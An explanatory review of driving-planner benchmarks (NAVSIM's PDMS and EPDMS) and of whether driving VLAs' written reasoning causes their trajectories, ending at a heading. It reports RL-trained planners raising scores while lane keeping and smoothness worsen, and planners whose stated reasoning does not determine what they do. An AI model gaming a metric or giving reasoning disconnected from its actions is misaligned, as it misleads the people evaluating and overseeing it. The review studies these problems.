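PDMS is short for Predictive Driver Model Score. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines it for a single scene as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The simulated car does not follow the plan exactly. Ten times a second, a standard tracking controller called an LQR (linear quadratic regulator) computes steering and acceleration, and a bicycle model of the car moves accordingly. The five values describe the motion that results:

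- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. Some collisions don't count, for example when another car runs into the back of it.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves it.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of the distance the car could have covered safely. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with access to the true positions of everything in the scene.
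- TTC (time to collision) is 1 unless, at some moment, the car would soon hit another road user if it kept its speed and heading.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within fixed limits and 0 otherwise.

The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. A plan that gets full marks for everything except progress, where it scores 0.80, has a PDMS of (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. Raising progress to 0.90 lifts the PDMS to 0.958. The same plan would still score 0.958 if it ran along the wrong side of the road, provided that the car hit nobody and stayed on the tarmac, because the scorer computes a value for driving direction but gives it a weight of zero.

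A crash into another road user sets that scene's score to zero, but the benchmark averages over about 12,000 scenes, so more progress in other scenes can offset crashes. A planner that never crashes and reaches 0.80 progress in every scene would average 0.917. If a refinement step raised its progress to 0.90 but made it hit someone in 4 of every 100 scenes, its average would rise to 0.96 × 0.958 = 0.920. This example is invented, but it is a good reason to read the component scores before the total.

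Progress also explains most of the gap between human drivers and the top-scoring planners. Humans score 94.8 on the standard test, with full or nearly full marks for everything except progress, where they get 87.5. A planner can beat them only by covering more ground, which isn't obviously better driving. The human score is high partly because the designers removed scenes in which the human's own path scored below 80, to filter out labelling errors and make sure that every scene had an acceptable solution.

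Small score differences between separately trained planners may be due to chance. Three training runs of the same planner, TransFuser, scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. This caution doesn't apply in the same way to add-ons such as TOAD, which don't change the network's weights, because NAVSIM gives a deterministic planner the same score every time.

### What EPDMS adds

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the second version of the benchmark, which closes the most obvious gap. Its extended score is

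EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC, which covers driving direction, falls to 0.5 if the car travels at least 2 metres against the traffic within a second, and to 0 at 6 metres. TLC covers traffic lights. LK, lane keeping, is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for about two seconds outside a junction. HC applies the old comfort test to the planned motion joined to the car's recent motion. EC compares two successive plans and fails them if their motions differ too much. Driving at least 6 metres against the traffic within a second now reduces the whole score to 0. Raising progress from 0.80 to 0.90 now adds 0.031 to the score instead of 0.042.

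The new version also waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. This helps when, for example, everybody has to cross the centre line to get around a parked van. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may also hide real failures, because people don't always drive well.

The official test has a second stage, in which the planner plans again from positions around the place where the human driver ended up four seconds later. The designers generate synthetic camera images for these positions before any planner runs. Results from the positions closest to the end of the planner's first plan count most. The benchmark multiplies the scores of the two stages, so a planner that scores 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second gets 0.54.

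Many papers report EPDMS on the ordinary scenes without the second stage, a practice Cao and colleagues discourage. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that its planner's EPDMS drops from 90.4 on NAVSIM's ordinary test to 48.3 on navhard, the harder set.

### How comfort enters the score

Zhu and colleagues list the limits behind the comfort term in PDMS:

| Quantity | Limit |
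|---|---|
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Jerk, all directions together | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Jerk along the direction of travel | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Rate of turn | 0.95 rad/s |
| Change in rate of turn | 1.93 rad/s² |

Breaching any limit at any moment sets the comfort term to 0, and a trajectory that stays below all the limits gets full marks. Zhu and colleagues counted only 410 failures in 291,504 evaluations on the standard test, or 0.14%. The sideways check cannot fail, because the motion model always outputs zero for that quantity. On the navhard scenes, DiffusionDrive, its RL-trained successor and the human drivers reached on average only about a third of the limit they came closest to. Every planner in the *FlowR2A* results table has a comfort rating between 99.8 and 100. Because the comfort term is already so close to its maximum,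 a rise in PDMS is very unlikely to come from a more comfortable ride.

Measuring how well the limits match what passengers feel would require passengers' ratings of the same rides, and the score uses none. The limits are generous. A car could swing from braking at 2 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s² and back again, once every two seconds, and pass every check with a jerk of 4 m/s³. Most passengers would probably find that very unpleasant. Slow, repeated swaying, a common cause of car sickness, can also stay within all the limits, and a four-second plan is barely long enough to contain one sway. Passing the comfort test is therefore very weak evidence that a ride is comfortable, though failing it is a fair sign of a rough ride.

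The comfort term has more room to move on HUGSIM, where ECO's smoothing raised it sharply for some planners.

### When the score becomes the target

Many of the methods that raise these scores also train or search on them. This invites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise it. Ang and colleagues, who train their planner towards trajectories that a learned scorer rates highly, warn that maximising such a scorer directly can exploit its errors, and they limit how far each round of training moves the planner. *FlowR2A* reports a related problem with the true score. Plans with a high reward often lie right at the edge of a hard safety limit, and aiming for a higher reward made the planner more aggressive and its overall results worse. Higher targets helped only after the developers added safety information for each moment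 of the plan.

Zhu and colleagues found three ways a NAVSIM score can fail to reflect the driving behind it. The score omits some behaviour, its thresholds hide some differences, and the controller removes some flaws in a plan before scoring.

To test for omissions in PDMS, Zhu and colleagues took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, keeping the speed the same. They kept 42 pairs, from 37 scenes, in which both versions avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly equal progress and had identical time-to-collision and comfort values. The shifted car drove an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, but the average difference in PDMS was only 0.00002. Information about driving direction was already available to the scorer. When Zhu and colleagues added it to the formula as a multiplier, as EPDMS does, the scores of the same 42 wrong-way plans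 fell by 0.797 on average.

Thresholds similarly hide differences. DiffusionDrive's successor chooses among 800 candidate plans per scene. In 274 of 450 hard scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDMS, with an average of 147 candidates per tie. Peak sideways acceleration among the tied plans ranged from about 1 m/s² for smooth plans to more than 6 m/s² for plans that swerved. On another benchmark, nuPlan, RL raised the driving score of the planner Plan-R1, but its peak jerk along the direction of travel also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. An increase this small would hardly bother a passenger, but a pass-or-fail comfort test can't register this kind of change.

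The third blind spot comes from the controller. NAVSIM scores the motion after tracking, which smooths out much of a jagged plan. After RL, ReCogDrive-2B's planned accelerations peaked at 2.84 m/s² on average, up from 1.14, but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Zhu and colleagues also smoothed the plans of DiffusionDrive's successor with a moving average. This removed at least 70% of the jitter in heading but changed PDMS by less than 0.01. They tried three finer-grained comfort formulas, which still score the motion after tracking. The successor kept its lead over the original DiffusionDrive under all three, though one cut the lead by a third on the hard scenes.

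Zhu and colleagues point out that a jagged plan is not necessarily a fault if the controller turns it into a smooth ride. But the planner's score then depends partly on the controller.

#### Planners before and after RL

The next table compares released planners before and after RL on the standard test. Heading jitter measures the total unevenness in how the planned heading changes from one waypoint to the next. Smoothing distance is the farthest that a moving average shifts any waypoint. Lower is better for both.

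| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (rad) | Smoothing distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.105 → 0.288 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.109 → 0.281 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.116 → 0.212 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.103 → 0.387 |
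| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.157 → 0.126 |

In the first four rows, the score rose while lane keeping got worse and the plans became less smooth. The DiffusionDrive row compares two released versions, so RL may not be the only difference between them.

NoRD is the counterexample, showing that optimising a score doesn't have to worsen the behaviour the score leaves out. Its score rose more than any other's, and its lane keeping, driving direction and smoothness all improved. It started from a much lower score, which left more to gain, and it chooses from a fixed list of human-like trajectories, which may keep jagged plans out. Zhu and colleagues consider both explanations plausible but tested neither.

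NoRD also shows that a component of the score can mislead. After RL, its progress value rose by 0.091, yet its plans became slower and 0.66 metres shorter on average. The value rose because there were fewer crashes and road departures. PDMS counts progress as zero in any scene where the car hits a road user or leaves the road, and NoRD passed both tests in 92.3% of scenes after RL, up from 81.7%. In the scenes it passed, its progress was practically unchanged.

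The other RL planners did less well on the official two-stage EPDMS test, which has a broader set of rules. The two ReCogDrive planners each lost 0.008 and Qwen-Drive gained 0.003, changes too small to distinguish from zero. All three made more progress and left the road less often, but their successive plans agreed much less, with ReCogDrive-2B's extended comfort in the first stage falling from 0.764 to 0.329. NoRD's total rose from 0.178 to 0.257.

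Adding the missing rule to the search target can help directly. When TOAD searched for a high PDMS, the candidates its scorer ranked highest drove the wrong way more often. Compliance with driving direction rose slightly in a version of TOAD that included it in the search target.

### Changing the controller can reverse the gain

In the NAVSIM tests above, the car followed each four-second plan to its end without replanning. Zhu and colleagues also tested the planners in a simulator called WorldEngine, where the planners could replan every half second over four seconds. They ran every scene with two execution interfaces. In one, the tracking controller and bicycle model moved the car. In the other, called playback, the simulator put the car at the position the plan gave for half a second later.

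They held everything else fixed: the planners' weights, the 288 scenes, the recorded traffic, the image rendering, the random seeds and the scoring. For each planner, the first plan in every scene was identical under both interfaces. Any difference in the outcome therefore had to come from how the car moved and what the planner received as input afterwards. The table gives PDMS before and after optimisation, with changes calculated from unrounded scores:

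| Planner | Tracking controller | Playback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 (+0.136) | 0.787 → 0.398 (−0.388) |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 (+0.218) | 0.688 → 0.452 (−0.236) |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 (+0.158) | 0.690 → 0.490 (−0.200) |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 (+0.186) | 0.516 → 0.672 (+0.156) |
| DrivoR with TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 (+0.073) | 0.761 → 0.854 (+0.093) |

RL made Qwen-Drive leave the road in fewer scenes with the tracking controller (27, down from 66) but in more scenes with playback (111, up from 26).

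Replanning seems to cause the damage. When Zhu and colleagues froze the RL planner's first plan for the full four seconds, switching to playback changed the score by only 0.005. With replanning, the planner kept revising the speed upwards. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the RL planner's plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. Half a second later, a new plan would replace that slowdown with a higher speed. In one scene, the car went from 5 to 17 m/s this way and left the road at a junction. On the 288 scenes, the average upward revision was 2.17 m/s under playback and 0.58 m/s with the tracking controller.

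A tracking controller is much closer to a real car than playback is, since no car can jump onto its planned position. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that RL made Qwen-Drive dangerous, but strong evidence that the gain depended on the combination of planner and controller. A production car's controller would also differ from NAVSIM's. Zhu and colleagues have not isolated which feature of the motion causes the reversal. Their scenes were short, had traffic that didn't react, and came from a list of cases in which another planner had failed.

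### How a planner blind to traffic outscored human drivers

A score can also be wrong because the software behind it is faulty. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, audited NAVSIM's second version with a probe called Ignore-All, a planner that drives straight ahead with no information about other road users or the route. A sound score should rank it last. On the full standard test, without the second stage, it got an EPDMS of 79.6, above a replay of the human drivers (74.0), DiffusionDrive (73.7) and PDM-Closed (67.1). A second probe, which follows the route but also has no information about traffic, got 79.2.

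Before the simulated car moves, the scorer discards the speeds in a plan and re-estimates them from the waypoints by solving a system of equations. With the software versions that Wei and colleagues installed from the benchmark's public instructions, the pseudoinverse routine that solves these equations returned nonsense in almost every scene. In one saved example, it returned a starting speed of −491 m/s instead of about 12.5 m/s, and the simulated car shot off the road. In the replays of human driving, the typical deviation from the recorded path was 7 kilometres.

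The human reference also went through this faulty step and left the road. Because the human appeared to have failed, the forgiveness rule turned the planners' failures into passes. If only the planners had gone through the step, nearly all of them would have scored close to zero and someone would have noticed. Ignore-All's failures became passes in more than 99.9% of scenes for each of three rules: staying on the road, driving direction and lane keeping. Collisions still counted, but a car several kilometres away rarely hits anyone, and by chance Ignore-All had fewer at-fault collisions (4.9% of scenes) than the human replay (10.7%).

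Wei and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. With forgiveness off and the fault still present, human replay and the probe both scored 0.00. With forgiveness on and a different solver, the order came right. The following results are for 450 scenes, all with forgiveness on:

| Software | Ignore-All | Human replay | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected versions, original solver | 81.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
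| Affected versions, direct solver | 43.9 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
| Affected versions, alternative pseudoinverse | 45.7 | 66.1 | 59.2 |
| Newer numerical libraries, original solver | 12.5 | 98.8 | 87.6 |

Every repair ranks the probe last, but their results differ in almost every other respect. The same human driving scores anywhere from 62.8 to 98.8 depending on the repair, so a refinement gain of one or two points means little unless both planners were scored with exactly the same software.

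The audit covers one software configuration on one type of processor. Wei and colleagues can't tell how many published results the fault affected, because papers rarely list their numerical libraries. At least one result seems unaffected. When they rescored a published set of plans, the newer libraries reproduced its reported two-stage score of 41.7, while the affected versions gave 0. Cao and colleagues had warned that a different version of one library, numpy, could change the scores, and they recommend submitting plans to their official server for this reason.

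### Do the scores agree with other simulators?

The blind spots might matter less in practice if a higher NAVSIM score also meant better driving in an independent closed-loop test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM as essentially an open-loop test, because the planner plans once and nothing in the scene responds. Bench2Drive, which runs on the graphics-based simulator CARLA, is fully closed-loop, and the other vehicles react to the car.

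*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the car supplier Bosch, uses published results to compare how eight planners rank on both benchmarks. The comparison uses Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. PDMS and Bench2Drive's driving score had a correlation of 0.90. Among the components of PDMS, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score (0.83), followed by staying on the road (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and avoiding collisions (0.45). Distance from the human path, an older measure, had a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, which could easily be chance.

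With only eight planners, the correlations are very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 0.90 for progress is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98, and the 0.45 for collisions with anything from about −0.4 to 0.9. The data therefore can't really establish that progress predicts the closed-loop result better than collision avoidance does. Two other features of the data favour progress in this comparison. The eight collision ratings vary little, from 97.8 to 99.5, and Bench2Drive's driving score is itself the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties. The same planner's driving score can also vary by around 5 points from run to run.

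Of the eight planners, SafeDrive scores best on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. It ranks third on PDMS but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive can penalize as driving too slowly. But they also say that their version of the driving score reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so caution may explain less than they suggest. SafeDrive and DiffRefiner have almost the same EPDMS, 87.5 and 87.4, but their driving scores are 66.8 and 87.1.

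Cao and colleagues tested far more planners, running 83 through both their two-stage test and nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. The two sets of scores had a linear correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage version of the test. The two studies' main results are very close, but they measured different things. All 83 planners received the true positions of other road users, so the comparison leaves out errors in reading camera images. Many were variants of the same few designs, and they ranged from planners that simply hold the car's speed to strong ones. A score can sort such a wide range well and still rank two good planners wrongly when they are one point apart. The test also left out lane keeping, traffic lights and extended comfort, which nuPlan's closed-loop score doesn't support. Some of the agreement comes from shared definitions, because the NAVSIM designers built PDMS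 as a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score. Bench2Drive provides a more independent check, but with only a tenth as many planners.

Both comparisons are between simulators, so their value also depends on how realistic the simulators are. Images seem to be the smaller problem for rankings. When Cao and colleagues replaced real camera images with synthetic ones from the same positions, a planner trained on real images became noticeably worse at marking out roads and vehicles, but its EPDMS fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. Moving the car to unfamiliar positions lowered it to 44.2. Zhu and colleagues saw a bigger effect from images in WorldEngine, where rendered images lowered Qwen-Drive's PDMS by 0.079 before RL and 0.071 after. Each drop is almost three times the planner's gain from RL on the standard test, but the two are similar enough that the planner can still be compared before and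 after RL.

Traffic is hard to simulate realistically. In the second version of NAVSIM, other cars follow a simple rule for keeping their distance and stay on the centre line of their lane, and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner's car does. The benchmark may not penalise a planner that gains progress by forcing its way into gaps, but on a real road the other driver might brake hard or refuse to yield. Cao and colleagues do not show or claim that their score predicts how a vehicle performs on real roads.

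### What a score gain allows a developer to claim

A higher benchmark score supports a claim only about the scorer, execution interface and set of scenes used in the test. The Qwen-Drive result supports the claim that RL raised PDMS by 0.136 over four seconds of replanning, with an LQR controller, in 288 difficult scenes with recorded traffic. It does not show that RL made Qwen-Drive safer, and the playback result contradicts that broader claim for a different execution interface.

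A developer can support a broader claim with further measurements. A claim about comfort requires numbers for peak acceleration and jerk, reported separately for the plan and the executed motion. A claim about safety requires counts of collisions and road departures, and repeat tests with another controller and with traffic that reacts. Wei and colleagues would also report the versions of the numerical libraries and the score of a planner that receives no information about traffic. If that planner scores well, the other scores are no evidence of careful driving around other people.

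## Does the reasoning a planner writes out determine where it drives?

In the driving VLAs tested, the written reasoning influences the trajectory but doesn't determine it, and the size of the influence varies greatly between models. In AutoVLA, the text and the trajectory usually agree on whether the car goes left or right, yet rewriting the text hardly changes the trajectory. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, text about a vehicle that isn't there can slow the car down considerably. Anyone using such text to explain what a car did, for instance after a crash, needs to know how much the text influences the trajectory in that model.

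### How text reaches the trajectory

The main example is NVIDIA's planner Alpamayo-R1 (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025). Its larger part, a language model called Cosmos-Reason, takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a sentence or two of reasoning. A smaller network, the decoder, then produces the trajectory by diffusion. It starts from random numbers and turns them, in five or ten steps, into an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Simple equations of motion convert these values into waypoints. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor, including 70 to write the reasoning.

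While a language model runs, it stores intermediate results for every piece of its input and output. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of Alpamayo's decoder has access to everything stored by the matching layer of the language model, including the results for the images, the car's past motion and the text. Information about a stopped truck can therefore reach the trajectory either through the written reasoning or directly from the results stored for the images.

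*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes two other designs. AutoVLA uses a single network that writes its reasoning and then continues with pieces of motion from a fixed list, so each choice of motion depends partly on the text. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, and then its language model passes a list of numbers, but not the written words, to a separate planner. In all these designs, the images can affect the trajectory without going through the text.

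### What NVIDIA trained and measured

Alpamayo-R1 was trained to write its reasoning on about 700,000 video clips with labels that NVIDIA calls chains of causation. Each label contains a driving decision, the things in the scene that led to it, and a short text linking them. The decision comes from a fixed list of seven options for speed, such as yielding, and eight for direction, such as a lane change. Labellers choose a moment about half a second before the driver reacts and may cite only what was visible in the two seconds before that moment, so they can't attribute braking to a pedestrian who appears later. They do watch the following six seconds to find out what the driver decided. People checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest.

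Such a label is someone else's explanation of why the driver braked. The labeller knew the recorded trajectory when choosing the decision, so the label always fits it. In training, the decoder therefore receives the image of the truck, the sentence about the truck and the recorded braking together. It can learn to brake from the image, the sentence or both, and imitation learning rewards all three equally.

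NVIDIA then applied RL with three rewards. For reasoning quality, a large model compares the text with the reference label and grades it from 0 to 5. For agreement, a program translates the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and gives 1 if the two match in both speed and direction and 0 otherwise. The last reward favours trajectories that are safe, smooth and close to the human's. The results are for a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters:

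| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement | ADE from the human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| RL on reasoning quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| RL on reasoning quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| RL on all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

NVIDIA's headline figures, a 45% gain in reasoning quality and a 37% gain in consistency, come from the third row. Both are gains on the measures the model was trained to raise, so they show that the training worked but are weak evidence of better reasoning by any other standard. The second row is more informative because it shows that when NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the text, the text improved but agreed less with the trajectory.

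NVIDIA also found that the text helps driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six trajectories was on average 0.87 metres from the human path, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained on the same clips without text. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road 11% of the time with text and 17% without. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. These gains could arise because the decoder uses the text while driving, or equally because learning to write about trucks, for example, taught the network to notice them.

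### Plausible text, matching text and text that causes the action

The text a planner writes is plausible if it gives a sensible reason that fits the scene, and it agrees with the action if the trajectory does what the text describes. The reasoning is faithful only if the text causes the action, meaning that different text would have led to a different trajectory.

In the stopped-truck example, the planner writes that the car should slow down because a truck is blocking the lane, and the trajectory brakes at 2.25 m/s². The text is plausible and agrees with the trajectory. But if the decoder responds only to the image of the truck, then the truck causes both the text and the braking, and the text has no effect on the trajectory. An engineer could replace the text with a sentence about a clear lane and a steady speed, leave the images unchanged, and get exactly the same braking.

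Let x be the images and other inputs, c the text and a the trajectory. The planner draws the text from p(c | x) and then the trajectory from p(a | c, x). If the second distribution is the same for every c, the text has no effect on the trajectory. If it depends only on c, the scene influences the trajectory entirely through the text, which causal analysis calls a complete mediator. Real planners can lie anywhere between these two cases. To find out where a planner lies, researchers replace c while holding x fixed.

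*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a planner computes its trajectory through a chain of written steps, every step must be consistent with the one before it. The converse is false, because a planner can write a consistent chain and compute the trajectory in some other way. NVIDIA's agreement score therefore can't establish that the text causes the action, however high it gets.

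The same researchers asked an annotator to compare the text that Alpamayo models wrote for 200 scenes before and after RL. RL often brought the trajectory closer to the human's even where the text was no different or had become worse. This shows that the trajectory can improve without the text improving, though it doesn't prove that the text has no effect on the trajectory.

### Training planners with and without reasoning

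Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, studied the question by training planners on different inputs. They built DriveMind, a corpus of about 50,000 samples from 61 types of situation in nuPlan's recorded drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample from the true positions of nearby objects, the state of the traffic lights and the path the human driver then took. The planner receives images and a written list of the car's current state, past positions and navigation goal. The corpus keeps these parts separate, so the researchers could leave out one at a time and train a new planner on the rest.

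Their main series used Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with seven billion parameters. The table shows nuPlan scores out of 100 for plans of three seconds:

| What the planner trained with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning text and the full list | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Images and the full list, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| The full list only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.5% |
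| Images and reasoning, no past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.1% |
| Images and reasoning, none of the list | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.6% |

Leaving out the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference, but leaving out the list of the car's state, history and goal lowered the open-loop score by 38 points. LLaVA-1.6, another open model, also did as well without images and reasoning as with them. Song and colleagues conclude that the planner extrapolates from the car's motion and that the text is a by-product of training. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

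The large drop in the last row is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A still image doesn't show how fast the car is going or where its passengers want to go, so even a planner with excellent reasoning would do worse without that information. The blind planner's result is more striking, but if a planner can score over 92 with no images, three-second plans in nuPlan seldom require a reaction to anything outside the car.

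Two smaller experiments support the hypothesis more directly. When the researchers added a sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed to the written list, the planned endpoint moved 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as that speed alone would carry the car. When they mirrored the car's past path from left to right, the new trajectory turned the wrong way in every sample they inspected, while the written reasoning still supported the correct direction.

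#### Why separate training runs can't settle the matter

Comparing a planner trained with text to one trained without it doesn't show whether the first planner uses its text, because the two are different networks. The planner without text evidently learned to drive from its other inputs, but the planner with text may still depend on what it writes, just as one driver may rely completely on a satnav for a route that another knows by heart. Even if the planner with text had driven better, the extra training material might have improved its perception, and the sentences it writes on the road might still have no effect.

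The only way to find out how a trained network uses its text is to change the text in that network. Song and colleagues ran one such test, replacing the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another situation. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. This is good evidence that the text hardly affected how well the planner did in this test, but the score doesn't measure how far the trajectory moved. The score also stayed above 92 when they replaced the images with a contradictory scene, so the test could hardly have detected a change in how the planner responded to the scene.

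Song and colleagues also tried RL, but it didn't restore the link. They rewarded position, speed and answer format, not agreement between the text and the trajectory, so the result is weak evidence about NVIDIA's method.

### Editing the text of finished planners

Manalu and colleagues ran the more direct test on four released models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. The released Alpamayo-R1 was trained only with imitation learning, so it isn't the RL-trained version for which NVIDIA reported the 37% figure. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same design and was trained with RL.

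For each scene, they let the model write its reasoning, changed the text, fed it back in and recorded the new trajectory. One edit deleted the text and another replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. Three edits changed the decision: a language model rewrote it, a fixed template negated it, or a decision from another scene took its place. "Nudge left", for example, might become "nudge right". Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, so the researchers also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. The effect of an edit T in scene s is then

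Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s)

where d is the average distance (ADE) between the new trajectory and the one from the unedited text. A value near zero means that changing the meaning moved the car no further than rewording did. For scale, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. All values are averages in metres:

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Negated | Rewritten | Cameras blanked |
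|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to whether normal text is present than to what it means. Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to meaning. Deleting its text barely changes the trajectory, but all three changes of meaning have a clear effect. Rewriting the decision has the largest effect, 19.5% of that of blanking the cameras. Measured at the endpoint alone, it is 2.1 metres, or 23%.

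#### Removing the object that the text mentions

The researchers then changed the images instead of the text. They erased the object that the model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and had the model write new text and plan again. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The models never wrote as if the erased object were still there, which is good evidence that the text reflects what is in the images.

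The trajectory didn't always change when the written reasoning did. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed nearly the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches happen.

#### Stated direction and actual direction

For unedited text that announced a move to the left or right, they checked on which side the trajectory ended:

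| Model and dataset | Ended on the stated side | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 scenes | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 scenes | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 scenes | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 scenes | 46% | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's trajectories nearly always go in the direction given in its text, but the text has little effect on them. On the same two datasets, rewriting the decision in the text moves the trajectories by only 0.2 to 0.3 metres. A likely reason is that AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left can directly produce both the text and the turn.

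### How much do these numbers prove?

#### Blanked cameras as a yardstick

Blanking the cameras removes the road, the lanes and all traffic at once, and the network's training data probably included no such input. The resulting trajectory may be close to arbitrary. Editing one sentence of the written reasoning would rarely change the trajectory as much, even in a planner that followed its text exactly.

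It would be better to compare the shift with how far the trajectory would move if the planner fully carried out the new decision. That distance depends heavily on the decision. Suppose a planner nudges half a metre to the right and the edited text calls for half a metre to the left. Full compliance would move no waypoint by more than a metre, so an average shift of 0.64 metres would be a strong response. Now suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the edited text calls for braking to a stop at 2 m/s². Full compliance would move the waypoints by an average of 13.5 metres over 6.4 seconds, so 0.64 metres would be a very weak response. The published averages mix such cases. The 19.5% is therefore useful for comparing edits within one model, but it doesn't mean that the text determines a fifth of the decision.

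#### Text that contradicts the images

Many of the edits make the text false. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and the edited text describes a clear road, a good planner should still stop. Foutter and colleagues' strict definition of faithfulness would count stopping as a failure, since it allows the scene to affect the trajectory only through the text. For safety, it is better if the images can also affect braking directly.

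If the planner would have stopped regardless of the text, the text isn't the reason it stopped, and an investigator can't use it to explain the stop. The fairest tests would edit the text to call only for actions that the scene permits. Where a car could safely either wait behind a parked van or pass it, following the edited text would be safe, so ignoring it would be hard to excuse as caution.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) comes closer to this by using an empty road in the CARLA simulator, where braking is unnecessary but mostly harmless. Inserting text about braking into Alpamayo-1.5 lowered the planned speed by about one standard deviation, and text about accelerating raised it by 0.6 standard deviations. The effect accumulated when the car drove, and after 5.9 seconds a car with inserted text about another vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. This is the strongest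 evidence so far that text can affect how a driving VLA behaves, although it comes from seven runs per condition in a simulator whose images look different from the model's training data.

It also shows that this influence can be harmful, because a planner that acts on its text will also act on the text's mistakes. On another empty route, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, got stuck and failed to finish in all four attempts.

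#### Nudges and bends in the endpoint test

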